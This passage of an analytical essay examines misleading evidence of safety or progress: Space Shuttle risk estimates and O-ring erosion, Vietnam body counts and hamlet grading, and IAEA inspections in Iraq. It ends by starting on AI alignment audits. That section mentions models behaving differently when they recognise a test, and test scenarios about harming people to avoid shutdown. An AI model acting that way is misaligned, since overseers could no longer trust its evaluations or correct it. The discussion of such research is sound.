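| Teledyne, 1983 | About 1 in 100 | The boosters |
| NASA's Johnson Space Center, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 | A fracture in a booster's case or joints |
| Planning Research Corporation, 1988 | 1 in 78 | Loss of a Shuttle from launch to release of the payload |
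| Update for NASA, mid-1990s | 1 in 248 | A catastrophic accident, after safety improvements |
| Actual record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135 (about 1 in 68) | Loss of a Shuttle at any stage |

The Planning Research Corporation said its estimate of 1 in 78 could be off by a factor of two. (The Los Angeles Times attributes the figure to another contractor, Science Applications International.) Five weeks after the Challenger disaster, NASA's chief engineer was still defending 1 in 100,000 before Congress. He appears to have used a target as an estimate, since he added, "that is our design objective".

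The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, Feynman reports failure estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. The shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights fits the pessimists much better. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in that many flights would be about 39%. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 1 in 11,000.

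NASA later concluded that the early flights had been riskier than even the pessimists thought. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's modern risk model, which drew on thirty years of flight experience, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The model put the risk of loss on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). A newspaper account quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) instead gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The newspaper's figures may be somewhat high, since they imply that NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights before its first loss.

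The Shuttle's programme manager said of the new figures that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for an estimate like 1 in 9, which depends on knowledge gained from two accidents, but it doesn't excuse the estimate of 1 in 100,000, because NASA's contractor had reported the failure record of solid rockets by 1982.

### The rule of three

A run of clean flights proves less than people tend to think, and the amount can be calculated. Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, one looks for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

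(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n.

The shortcut is too crude for four flights, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. The 24 flights before Challenger lower the bound to about 12%, which is still consistent with the retrospective study's figure of 1 in 9. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, NASA would have needed about 30,000 flights without a failure, which would have taken about 1,250 years at 24 flights a year.

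The bound means only that four clean flights could not rule out a 53% chance of failure. It is not an estimate of the Shuttle's risk, which nobody thought was that high. Under Bayes' rule, estimating the probability would also require a prior judgement. But the calculation shows how little could have been learned from the test series. A vehicle with a 1 in 9 per-flight chance of disaster would complete four flights safely 62% of the time, so the series had only a 38% chance of detecting a risk that large.

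The rule assumes that flights are independent, which made the Shuttle look safer than the evidence justified. All the boosters shared the same basic joint design, and the seals in those joints tended to suffer more damage in cold weather. Repeated launches in mild weather tested the joints under their easiest conditions, so the 24 flights provided less evidence of safety than 24 independent trials would have. Challenger then launched in colder weather than any previous Shuttle flight.

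Assuming unchanged risk normally makes a vehicle look less safe than it is, because engineers fix faults as they find them. This happened with the main engines, which had 13 of their 16 serious failures in the first half of their running time. But Hamlin found that the risk for the Shuttle as a whole barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the accidents. It also rose in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a federal directive, and more debris began to strike the Orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this increased total risk by about 80%.

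### Near misses read as reassurance

Under the rule of three, a flight also counts as clean whenever the vehicle comes back, whatever its condition. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealing each joint. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. The Rogers Commission describes this as the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint on any recovered booster. It happened eight months before the declaration, but nobody reported it at the top-level review before the third flight.

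As the damage recurred, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised the amount they considered acceptable. Before Challenger's last flight, officials noted that gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius on an earlier mission. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, they concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman objects that this misuses the term "safety factor." Engineers may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, and the surplus protects against unknown loads and flawed materials. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it still stands. Erosion to a third of the radius would have shown a margin only if engineers had known what controlled its depth. Without that knowledge, they could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next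 flight. They had a formula fitted to past data, but some of the data points lay at twice the predicted value.

After each such flight, the eroded ring suggested that the joint was dangerous, while the crew's safe return suggested that it was sound. Suppose the ring would erode on one flight in 50 if the joint were sound and on one flight in four if it were dangerous, and that a dangerous joint would still hold in nine out of ten cases of erosion. A safe return with an eroded ring would then be about eleven times as likely with a dangerous joint as with a sound one. Such a return should have lowered NASA's confidence, but officials gave most weight to the crew's survival, which was likely whether the joint was sound or dangerous.

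NASA similarly relaxed its standard for the main engines' turbine blades. Under the original rule, two samples had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify, and American aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure. After cracks appeared at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, NASA made that time the limit. Some then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Unlike an organisation that never detects its incidents, NASA had good data on these cracks, but it changed how it interpreted them.

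On 28 January 1986, hot gas burned through both O-rings in a joint of Challenger's right booster, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch. NASA and Thiokol staff had argued the day before about whether to launch in such cold, but more senior managers never heard about it. The faulty joint predated the declaration that the Shuttle was operational, so a Shuttle still labelled experimental might well have been lost too. But the label put more people at risk. It also made it harder to halt flights and fix the joint, because NASA had promised customers a schedule.

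NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months and redesigned the joint. The Shuttle then flew 87 missions without a loss, which by the rule of three supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 30 on the chance of loss per flight. The lower estimate of 1 in 248 therefore depended on analysis. Meanwhile, insulating foam repeatedly broke off the external tank and hit the Orbiter, which still returned each time. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" to both the O-rings and the foam: people gradually redefined an anomaly as normal. In January 2003, foam punctured the leading edge of Columbia's wing during launch, and on 1 February hot gas entered through the hole as the vehicle returned to Earth.

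### What design analysis and ground tests could add

NASA's engineers would have replied that they never relied on counting flights. They had years of design analysis and ground tests, and no one could fly 30,000 times to measure the risk statistically. They also had some reason to distrust numerical risk estimates. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back was below 5%. NASA abandoned the calculations and later landed six crews. Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability and safety, told IEEE Spectrum that his engineers had resolved to "build up confidence by design".

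This is a good reply in principle. Feynman describes how engineers can do it from the bottom up: they learn the limits of the materials, then test components, then assemble the whole engine, by which time they understand most of the ways it can fail. Experience with an older design can also substitute for flights. The Thor rocket failed in five of its first ten launches. When engineers built its successor, Delta, they replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and Benjamin and colleagues find that Delta began flying with almost no hidden risk.

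The Shuttle had less of this support than its predecessors. NASA tested the main elements separately and relied on mathematical models to certify the combination, without an uncrewed orbital flight. Engineers put the main engine together all at once, with relatively little preliminary study of its materials and parts. The flight software got more careful testing. Programmers checked it piece by piece, and an independent group then looked for errors as a hostile customer would. Feynman thought this system was excellent, and noted that managers had recently proposed cutting the tests because they considered them unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

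Even a careful analysis would have missed much of the risk. Both accidents involved one part of the vehicle damaging another, which tests of separate parts tend not to reveal. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an analysis would have given about 1 in 50. That is still 200 times the official figure of 1 in 10,000, and too high to justify putting a schoolteacher on board.

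Ground testing exposed the O-ring problem in 1977, when Thiokol filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened under load instead of closing as designed. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable and warned in writing of a catastrophic failure. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale firings with the propellant at temperatures down to 40°F, but the programme answered that existing and scheduled tests had "sufficiently verified" the joint. Marshall's managers did not accept until the summer of 1982, after further tests, that the second ring could not be relied on as a backup once the joint had opened. The Rogers Commission records that they removed the joint from the list of parts with a backup on 17 December, five months after the Shuttle was declared operational.

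## Measuring progress in the Vietnam War

American commanders in Vietnam had no sign of failure as clear as NASA's loss of a Shuttle, and no clear sign of success either, so they collected statistics on an enormous scale. In November 1967 they told the public that the end of the war was coming into view. Ten weeks later, their opponents attacked towns and cities all over South Vietnam.

### A war without front lines

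*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured the Vietnam War, explains why the army could not follow its progress on a map, as the Allies had in France in 1944. American combat troops arrived in South Vietnam in 1965 to fight the North Vietnamese army and the Vietcong, the communist insurgents of the south, and there was no front line to push back. American units could sweep an area without weakening the Vietcong's political organisation in its villages.

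Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted data to fill the gap. CNA, a defence research organisation, lists his three main tools as the body count, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) and a series of analytical reports on the war.

The body count was the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight. It suited the strategy of General William Westmoreland, the American commander, who wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Officials called the point at which losses would begin to exceed replacements the "crossover point". To know whether they had reached it, they needed to compare enemy losses with recruitment in the south and infiltration from the north. The body count covered only the losses, and intelligence agencies disagreed about the rest. In August 1967 a newspaper reported that Vietcong strength was 297,000 and rising, despite two years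 of heavy casualties.

Even a perfect count would have been hard to interpret, because the enemy usually decided when to fight. Daddis cites a Pentagon analysis from spring 1967 that concluded the enemy could limit its losses by controlling the pace of the fighting. A high body count could therefore mean that the Americans were winning or that North Vietnam had chosen to accept heavier losses. In November 1967, American troops reported 1,644 enemy dead around Dak To, near the Cambodian border. Westmoreland welcomed such battles, which let him use heavy firepower far from the towns, but North Vietnam's leaders had planned them partly to draw his forces away from those towns.

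The body count was also imperfect. Officers were under pressure to report high numbers, and several internal studies in late 1967 examined suspected errors but could recommend only that commanders take more care. William Peers, who commanded a division that year, defended the practice, rightly arguing that without some measure a commander never knows whether he is winning. However, a measure helps only if its results would be different when he is losing.

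### How an adviser graded a hamlet

The body count also did not measure *pacification*, the effort to secure the countryside and win its people over to the South Vietnamese government. In the autumn of 1966, McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to measure it, and the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) began operating in January 1967. Each month, about 250 American district advisers graded the country's roughly 13,000 hamlets. Each adviser had 37 to grade on average.

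The adviser's worksheet had 18 indicators. Half covered security (the Vietcong's military activity, its political activity, and the hamlet's defences) and half covered development (local government, health and schooling, and the economy). For each indicator, the adviser chose the best-fitting description, from E (worst) to A (best), and a computer combined the results into an overall grade. In an A hamlet, the Vietcong had gone, government officials lived locally and the people's welfare needs were met. In an E hamlet, officials slept somewhere safer and the adviser could see no economic development. Hamlets under Vietcong control had a separate category.

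*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), an evaluation the Army commissioned from a private contractor, converted the letters into numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averaged them. A hamlet that scored D on all nine security indicators and B on all nine development indicators would average (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) ÷ 18 = 3, which is a C. With this method, good schools and clinics could offset the presence of nearby guerrillas in a hamlet's score.

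Officials calculated the share of South Vietnamese who were "relatively secure" by adding the population of all A, B and C hamlets to that of secure towns and dividing by the total population. If a hamlet of 2,000 people rose from just below the line between D and C to just above it, all 2,000 were counted as relatively secure that month. The national share did not show how many people lived in hamlets close to that line. Of the 106 hamlets that Pool and colleagues surveyed, which were not a representative sample, about 40% were rated C and only one was rated A.

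### The claims of autumn 1967

Westmoreland's public and private forecasts became more optimistic during 1967. In March he warned President Johnson that the war could go on indefinitely unless the Vietcong fell apart or someone found a way to stop infiltration from the north. In April he told journalists that he saw no end in sight. By July he was assuring McNamara that "we are winning slowly but steadily".

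On 21 November 1967, General William Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy had been winning in 1965 but was now certainly losing, and that the war had reached a point where "the end begins to come into view". Two days earlier, he had said on television that the United States might be able to start reducing its commitment within two years.

The figures seemed to support him. The number of hamlets rated A had risen steadily from May to October, and by the end of the year the HES classed about two-thirds of the population as relatively secure. But demand for good news had also grown. In August Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him of a "general feeling that we are on a treadmill", and newspapers had begun to call the war a stalemate. Daddis finds that the American command gave HES results to the press before confirming them, although it had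 cautioned in its own documents that they might not be reliable until the middle of the year. In June it still did not have a complete list of hamlets.

Westmoreland claimed that the war was clearly going the right way, not that it was won. Even this weaker claim needed evidence that the indicators followed the course of the war. On 1 December, Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, came close to admitting a gap between the two when he told reporters that pacification was essentially a matter of converting people to the government's side. The HES worksheet gave advisers little room to record whether that was happening.

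### What Tet did to the figures

The attacks began on 30 and 31 January 1968, during Tet, the lunar new year holiday. Communist forces struck more than a hundred towns and cities, and in Saigon they entered the grounds of the American embassy. The share of the population that the HES classed as relatively secure fell to about 60% in February, a loss of more than a million people in a country of roughly 17 million. Johnson had announced a gain of about the same size for all of 1967 in his State of the Union address two weeks before Tet.

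The HES had little power to detect an offensive of this kind. An adviser would probably have given a quiet hamlet much the same grade whether the guerrillas there had been beaten, were saving their strength, or were slipping into the cities.

American soldiers had captured a document at Dak To that listed the objectives of the coming campaign, and by mid-January the CIA had identified specific targets. Senior officers discounted this more direct evidence because they put too much trust in attrition as a proxy and thought two years of it had left the enemy too weak for a nationwide offensive. One intelligence officer later admitted that even the complete battle plan "wouldn't have been credible to us".

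The attackers suffered very heavy losses, and the popular uprising they had hoped for did not happen. Edward Lansdale, an American expert on counterinsurgency, later argued that communist officials in the south had misled their leaders with overly optimistic reports, which persuaded Hanoi that the people would rise. If he was right, both sides went into Tet believing inflated accounts of their own progress.

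American commanders therefore had a good case that Tet was a military defeat for the enemy. But the public had just heard that the end was in sight, and part of the commanders' evidence was another body count. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought their side was making progress fell from about half in November to about a third in February. Unlike Sri Lanka's health officials, the American command had not stood down its forces after announcing success. The claims mostly harmed its credibility, so people doubted it even when it was largely right.

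### Campbell's law and the pressure on advisers

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, predicts damage both to an indicator and to the activity it monitors. The body count clearly illustrates the damage to the activity. One senior officer said in October 1967 that killing the enemy was "the name of the game". American units pursued large enemy formations and often left the local forces that protected villages with little support. By then, ground operations and bombing had made about three million South Vietnamese homeless. Such operations could even improve the pacification figures, because a family that fled from a contested hamlet to a secure town was then counted as secure.

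Evidence that advisers corrupted the HES scores is more mixed. Daddis describes a lieutenant who lowered his hamlets' security grades after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby. Several colonels promptly summoned him to explain. Another officer who reported a decline got a similar reception and said it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded another hamlet. Westmoreland noted in May 1967 that reports had again been too optimistic.

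Pool and colleagues looked for this problem in 40 districts from August 1967 and did not find it. All the provincial staff they interviewed denied using HES scores to judge advisers. Only one of the 40 district advisers said he took his superior's likely reaction into account, and only two reported pressure from South Vietnamese officials, which they had resisted. The interviews were anonymous, but people may still be reluctant to admit they shade their reports. The study took place while most headquarters were paying the HES little attention, and Pool and colleagues warned that superiors might start judging advisers by their scores as the system became more prominent.

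Both accounts could be correct. Even if no one rewarded good scores, advisers would have a reason to avoid reporting bad ones if those led to awkward questions. Suppose ten hamlets in a province improve each month and ten get worse. If advisers report all the improvements but only half of the declines, the province will show a net gain of five hamlets a month even though nothing has changed overall. In the evaluation's table of monthly changes, averaged by province, increases outnumber decreases by more than five to one. Conditions may have been improving, but the evaluation includes the caveat that some declines might have gone unreported.

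Advisers also had limited means of finding out what was happening. Fewer than half of those in the study had any training in Vietnamese. They visited hamlets more often than critics of the system tend to suggest, with about two in five seeing at least 80% of theirs. But visits were least common in unsafe districts, where they mattered most. Seven of the 11 advisers who considered their district unsafe saw fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 in the safest districts.

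The worksheet favoured things that an official could list. Advisers complained that it left out popular loyalty to the government, private schools and the growth of private business. Some advisers graded health care by counting visits from mobile medical teams, even when there was a good clinic nearby. These measures could rise while people felt worse off. In a CBS News survey in March 1967, 48% of South Vietnamese respondents said their lives had got worse over the past year.

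### Did the data fail, or the people who used them?

The system had defenders, then and later. In a survey after the war, three-quarters of the American generals who responded said the HES had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could have devised. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses HES records to study attacks on civilians and finds that the level of violence depended on how much territory each side controlled. An article in Small Wars Journal proposed a similar system for the war in Afghanistan.

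Pool and colleagues made the most careful defence of the HES. Their Vietnamese interviewers questioned 543 villagers and 66 local officials, and the researchers used the answers to produce independent grades. On security, the advisers' grades correlated at 0.53 with both the grades based on the hamlet chiefs' answers and those given by the study's own analysts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). On development, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.14. They concluded that the HES was a "reasonably reliable" guide to trends in security. Its advisers were more optimistic than the analysts, but a constant bias does not affect a trend.

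This is a fair point if the bias was constant, and the fall in the figures after Tet shows that the system could register a severe setback. But the study compared grades with interviews at one point in time, so it did not test whether changes in the grades matched changes on the ground. The bias may also have varied. Of 11 advisers who had been in their districts for three months or less, ten gave grades close to the analysts'. Of 13 who had been there for more than seven months, eight gave grades close to the analysts' and four gave more optimistic ones. The numbers are small, and the experienced advisers may have differed from the analysts because they knew more.

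The agreement between advisers and hamlet chiefs is also weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly half of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources. The correlation between advisers' grades and those of ordinary villagers was just 0.07. Their grades were within one letter of each other in 69% of hamlets, compared with 67% expected by chance. The interviewers could not safely visit the worst hamlets.

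Komer maintained that the HES was designed for management as well as for reporting progress. Management would have been a sensible use, since an adviser who knows that a hamlet lacks a school can act on it even if the national total is wrong. But the evaluation found that almost nobody used it that way in 1967. At most headquarters, an officer read the report mainly to prepare briefings. The worksheet had entries for how confident advisers were in their grades, but 27 of the 40 thought these entries had little or no value. The national percentage then reached the public without a margin of error.

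The data had serious faults, but the way officials used them seems to have been the greater failure. A rough monthly survey of security could help an adviser notice trouble or a headquarters decide where to send help. The claims of November 1967, however, required evidence that North Vietnam was running out of men or will, which the survey could not provide.

Connable (2012) blames the centralised, quantitative approach itself in *Embracing the Fog of War*, a RAND study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, and proposes "contextual assessment" instead. This would keep more of the local detail that is lost when a headquarters aggregates reports. It would probably have helped in Vietnam, where the same grade could mean different things in different districts. But written judgements can be optimistic too. Before 1967 the American command relied on narrative reports about pacification, and McNamara ordered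 a new system because he found them inadequate.

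## Nuclear inspections in Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, could count and weigh what it inspected, unlike American advisers in Vietnam, who had to grade things that nobody could count, such as a village's security. In November 1990 the IAEA announced that all the material it was monitoring in Iraq was accounted for. This was true, but Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme that relied mostly on other material and sites. In early 2003, IAEA inspectors with far greater powers found no sign that Iraq had revived the programme. They were right again, but the American government rejected their finding and invaded.

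### What Iraq had agreed to, and what inspectors saw

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each also signs a safeguards agreement that requires it to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Iraq concluded its agreement in 1972.

The most sensitive material Iraq declared was the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and very highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. Iraq's unused fuel alone contained 11.3 kg of uranium-235, according to the IAEA, so a missing fuel element would have been a serious warning.

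Inspectors had access to four locations at Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad, and usually came in April and November. In *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, an interview published by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former inspector in Iraq says that most buildings at Tuwaitha were not inspected. Iraq could also use the inspected buildings for other work between visits. He says the system assumed that countries that signed the treaty would comply with it.

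Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, records that the IAEA announced on 27 November 1990 that it could account for all the material under safeguards. Two weeks later, a member of Parliament asked the government to seek a report on how reliable the inspection was. The minister refused, saying the government had confidence in the IAEA's procedures (Hansard, 1990). But even a flawless inspection of the declared material could not have shown whether Iraq had an undeclared programme.

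### The programme uncovered in 1991

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687. Inspectors could now go anywhere without warning, question anyone and demand any document.

Iraq first claimed it had nothing to declare, then on 27 April submitted a list of nuclear materials and facilities that left out its enrichment and weapons plants. The first inspection began on 14 May. During the second, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and moved equipment away, but the inspectors photographed it. By 4 July, about seven weeks after inspections began, they had concluded that Iraq was secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnets to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) gives this chronology.

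On 18 July 1991 the IAEA's governing board correctly found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. On the same day, a British minister told Parliament, also correctly, that the IAEA had located all the uranium that was under safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

The hidden programme was large. According to the IAEA's record of a September board meeting, France's representative said Iraq had concealed about 100 tons of natural uranium as uranium dioxide. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of the agency's reports, lists undeclared enrichment plants and a site for developing and producing weapons. Explosives destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of floor space under the IAEA's supervision. But Iraq had made only a few grams of weapon-usable material. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) estimates that the long-range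 programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

Some of the hidden work took place at Tuwaitha itself, where Iraq had irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Inspectors could therefore account for every declared item in a building without knowing everything that happened inside it.

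Even the accurate count of November 1990 could give only brief assurance. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to turn the safeguarded reactor fuel into one or two weapons. It aimed to extract the uranium and convert it to metal by April 1991, but air raids stopped the work in January. In a 1995 report, the IAEA called the plan a "readily detectable violation", and inspectors would indeed have noticed the missing fuel. But on their usual timetable, they might not have noticed until April, when Iraq hoped to have the metal ready.

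### Correctness and completeness

The discoveries in Iraq gave new importance to the distinction between correct and complete declarations. A country's declaration is *correct* if everything in it is accurate, and *complete* if it includes everything the country should have declared. Iraq's accounts of its declared material were largely correct, but its declaration was very incomplete.

Perfect inspection of declared sites can show that a country's declaration was correct at the time of the visit. It provides little evidence that the declaration was complete, because a secret plant elsewhere does not change the weight of the declared fuel. Even if inspectors have visited every site on the list, they cannot calculate what share of all relevant sites they have covered unless they know what the list omits. A similar problem arises when government institutes test only the AI models that developers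 give them.

Suppose an assessor in the 1980s thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had a secret programme, and that an inspection of declared sites had a 5% chance of exposing such a programme, perhaps through a careless remark, and never raised a false alarm. A clean inspection would lower the assessor's estimate only to about 49%. Twenty clean inspections over a decade would lower it to 26% if they were independent. But inspectors kept returning to the same few places, so the inspections were not independent, and the long record should have lowered the estimate by much less.

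The former inspector in PNNL's interview denies that the IAEA failed and blames the limits that governments had placed on it. His argument is mostly persuasive, although he concedes that the agency could have done more with public information. By the late 1980s, Iraq's foreign purchases showed its interest in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and some governments knew more than they told the IAEA. Better use of this information might have exposed part of the programme. It would probably not have revealed the electromagnetic work, which Iraq did almost entirely with its own equipment.

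Canada's representative on the board argued in 1991 that the standard safeguards rules were not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately evaded them. This is a poor defence, since the rules are meant to catch countries that break their promises.

### The Additional Protocol

In the early 1990s the IAEA's board concluded that existing safeguards agreements already gave the agency the right and the duty to check completeness as well as correctness. But inspectors didn't have enough information and access to do it well. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement between a country and the IAEA.

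A country that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including some research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. These samples help them check whether the country has declared everything it must, because nuclear work can leave microscopic particles on walls and equipment. Inspectors can wipe up these particles with a cloth and send them to a laboratory, even if the country has removed the equipment and never declared the work.

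In a statement on Iran, the IAEA (2020) reported that inspectors had visited two undeclared locations and that uranium particles produced by human activity had been found at an undeclared location. Inspectors who could only count declared fuel could not have detected such particles. But the visits followed an August 2020 agreement with Iran, so even this wider access depended partly on Iran's cooperation.

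The protocol gives inspectors much less freedom than they had in Iraq under resolution 687. The former inspector objects to press descriptions of it as access "anytime, anywhere", which a country would hardly accept unless it had lost a war. The protocol also applies only to countries that agree to it. The Security Council demanded that Iran ratify it, but Iran did not comply with most of the relevant resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

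Inspectors still sometimes learn about hidden work only when a government reveals it. In 1993, South Africa announced that it had built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Syria told the IAEA in July 2026 about an undeclared site, where inspectors found natural uranium metal fuel rods.

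### The clean finding of 2003

By December 1998 the IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues in Iraq, though it still had questions about past weapons design and foreign help. Its inspectors then left and did not return until November 2002, when they came back under a new Security Council resolution, alongside a separate team that looked for chemical and biological weapons.

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) states that over the next four months, nuclear inspectors carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, nearly all without warning, and examined more than 1,600 buildings. Iraq gave them access to every place they requested, including presidential compounds and private homes. The inspectors also drove about 8,000 kilometres with radiation detectors. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003), an outside review, also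 described the access as unfettered.

The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. They also investigated specific reasons for suspicion:

- Documents that supposedly showed an agreement to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.
- Iraq had tried to import high-strength aluminium tubes, which some officials thought were for centrifuges. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets.
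- None of the magnets that Iraq declared could go directly into a centrifuge's magnetic bearing.

Such findings should have lowered confidence that a secret programme existed, both because inspectors had looked for one without finding it and because some of the evidence for one had turned out to be wrong.

The IAEA wanted another two to three months to finish its inspections, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. Only two of the 17 people it selected for interviews agreed to speak in private without a recording. On 17 March 2003 it withdrew its staff because war was imminent, and the invasion began three days later.

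### Why the finding deserved more weight

On 16 March 2003, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was wrong. He argued that the agency had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Iraq was doing, and saw no reason to trust it more this time (NBC News, *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney*, 2003).

The IAEA's results depended on its access. It missed the programme when it could visit only four locations at Tuwaitha, but discovered the electromagnetic work within seven weeks once it could go anywhere. Cheney's account also undermines his argument. He recalled hearing before the 1991 war that Iraq was eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, and learning afterwards that it had been one or two years away. American estimates had therefore been wrong too, and the inspections after the war helped correct them.

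He could have made a better case from Iraq's record of concealment. Even under resolution 687, Iraq hid parts of its centrifuge and weapons design work until 1995, when a general involved in the programme left the country. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) acknowledges that its monitoring could not guarantee the detection of a small group of centrifuges or a weapons study on a computer. The chance that the 2003 inspections would detect a weapons programme therefore depended on its size.

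Suppose Cheney had been 90% sure that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. If inspections had an 80% chance of exposing a programme large enough to make material for a bomb, and no chance of a false alarm, finding nothing should have lowered his confidence to 64%. Someone who began at 50% should have dropped to 17%. If the suspected programme was instead a small design effort that inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding, Cheney's confidence should have fallen only to 88%.

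These detection rates are assumptions, but there was some evidence that the inspectors' methods worked. Their survey of Iraq's rivers was sensitive enough to detect radioactive substances from permitted medical use. A small centrifuge workshop might have released much less, so the survey is stronger evidence against a large programme than a small one. Iraq would also have needed people and equipment, but the IAEA found that industrial capacity had deteriorated and that less than a third of the former centrifuge staff remained at the successor company.

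Cheney also argued that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, would rebuild his weapons programmes as soon as the world stopped watching. No inspection of present conditions could disprove that prediction, but the IAEA planned to continue monitoring Iraq with unannounced visits, much as Sri Lanka kept testing for malaria after its second campaign had eliminated the disease.

American investigators searched Iraq after the invasion, and their final report in 2004 did not confirm that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016). Cheney had already admitted in September 2003 that he was wrong to say Iraq had "reconstituted" its nuclear weapons, though he still defended the broader case about weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

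The nuclear claim was only one argument for the war, so accepting the IAEA's finding might not have prevented it. But doing so would have weakened an important part of the case, and inspectors could have gathered more evidence at little cost compared with an invasion. When the interviewer raised a French suggestion of another 30 or 60 days, Cheney agreed that it was a non-starter. He also said he was "hard-put to specify" what Saddam Hussein could credibly do to change the outcome. If no result would have changed the decision, further inspections could not have helped.

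In a later interview with NBC News, Cheney was more willing to rely on the IAEA's information about Iran because, he said, inspectors had more access there, whereas Iraq had expelled them. He was right to judge inspections by access, but wrong about Iraq in March 2003, when inspectors could go wherever they asked and left because of the coming invasion. Their clean finding deserved much more weight than the one from Tuwaitha in 1990, and treating the two alike helped to justify a war against a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

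## Alignment scores and the claim that alignment is nearly solved, 2025–2026

Developers want their AI models to be *aligned*, meaning roughly that the models try to do what their developers intend. They mostly check this by putting a model in staged situations and grading its conduct, but a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Scores improved quickly during 2025, and by early 2026 some researchers believed alignment was close to solved. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported some of the most striking figures but titled his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*.

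### How an automated audit produces a score

Leike considers automated audits the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. An audit uses three AI models and runs as follows:

1. Researchers give an *auditor* model a scenario to investigate. For example, the model under test might be running a shopping assistant for the dark web, or might face shutdown unless it harms people.
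2. The auditor talks to the model under test, called the *target*, and tries to draw it into misbehaving.
3. The target responds, and the exchange may continue for several turns.
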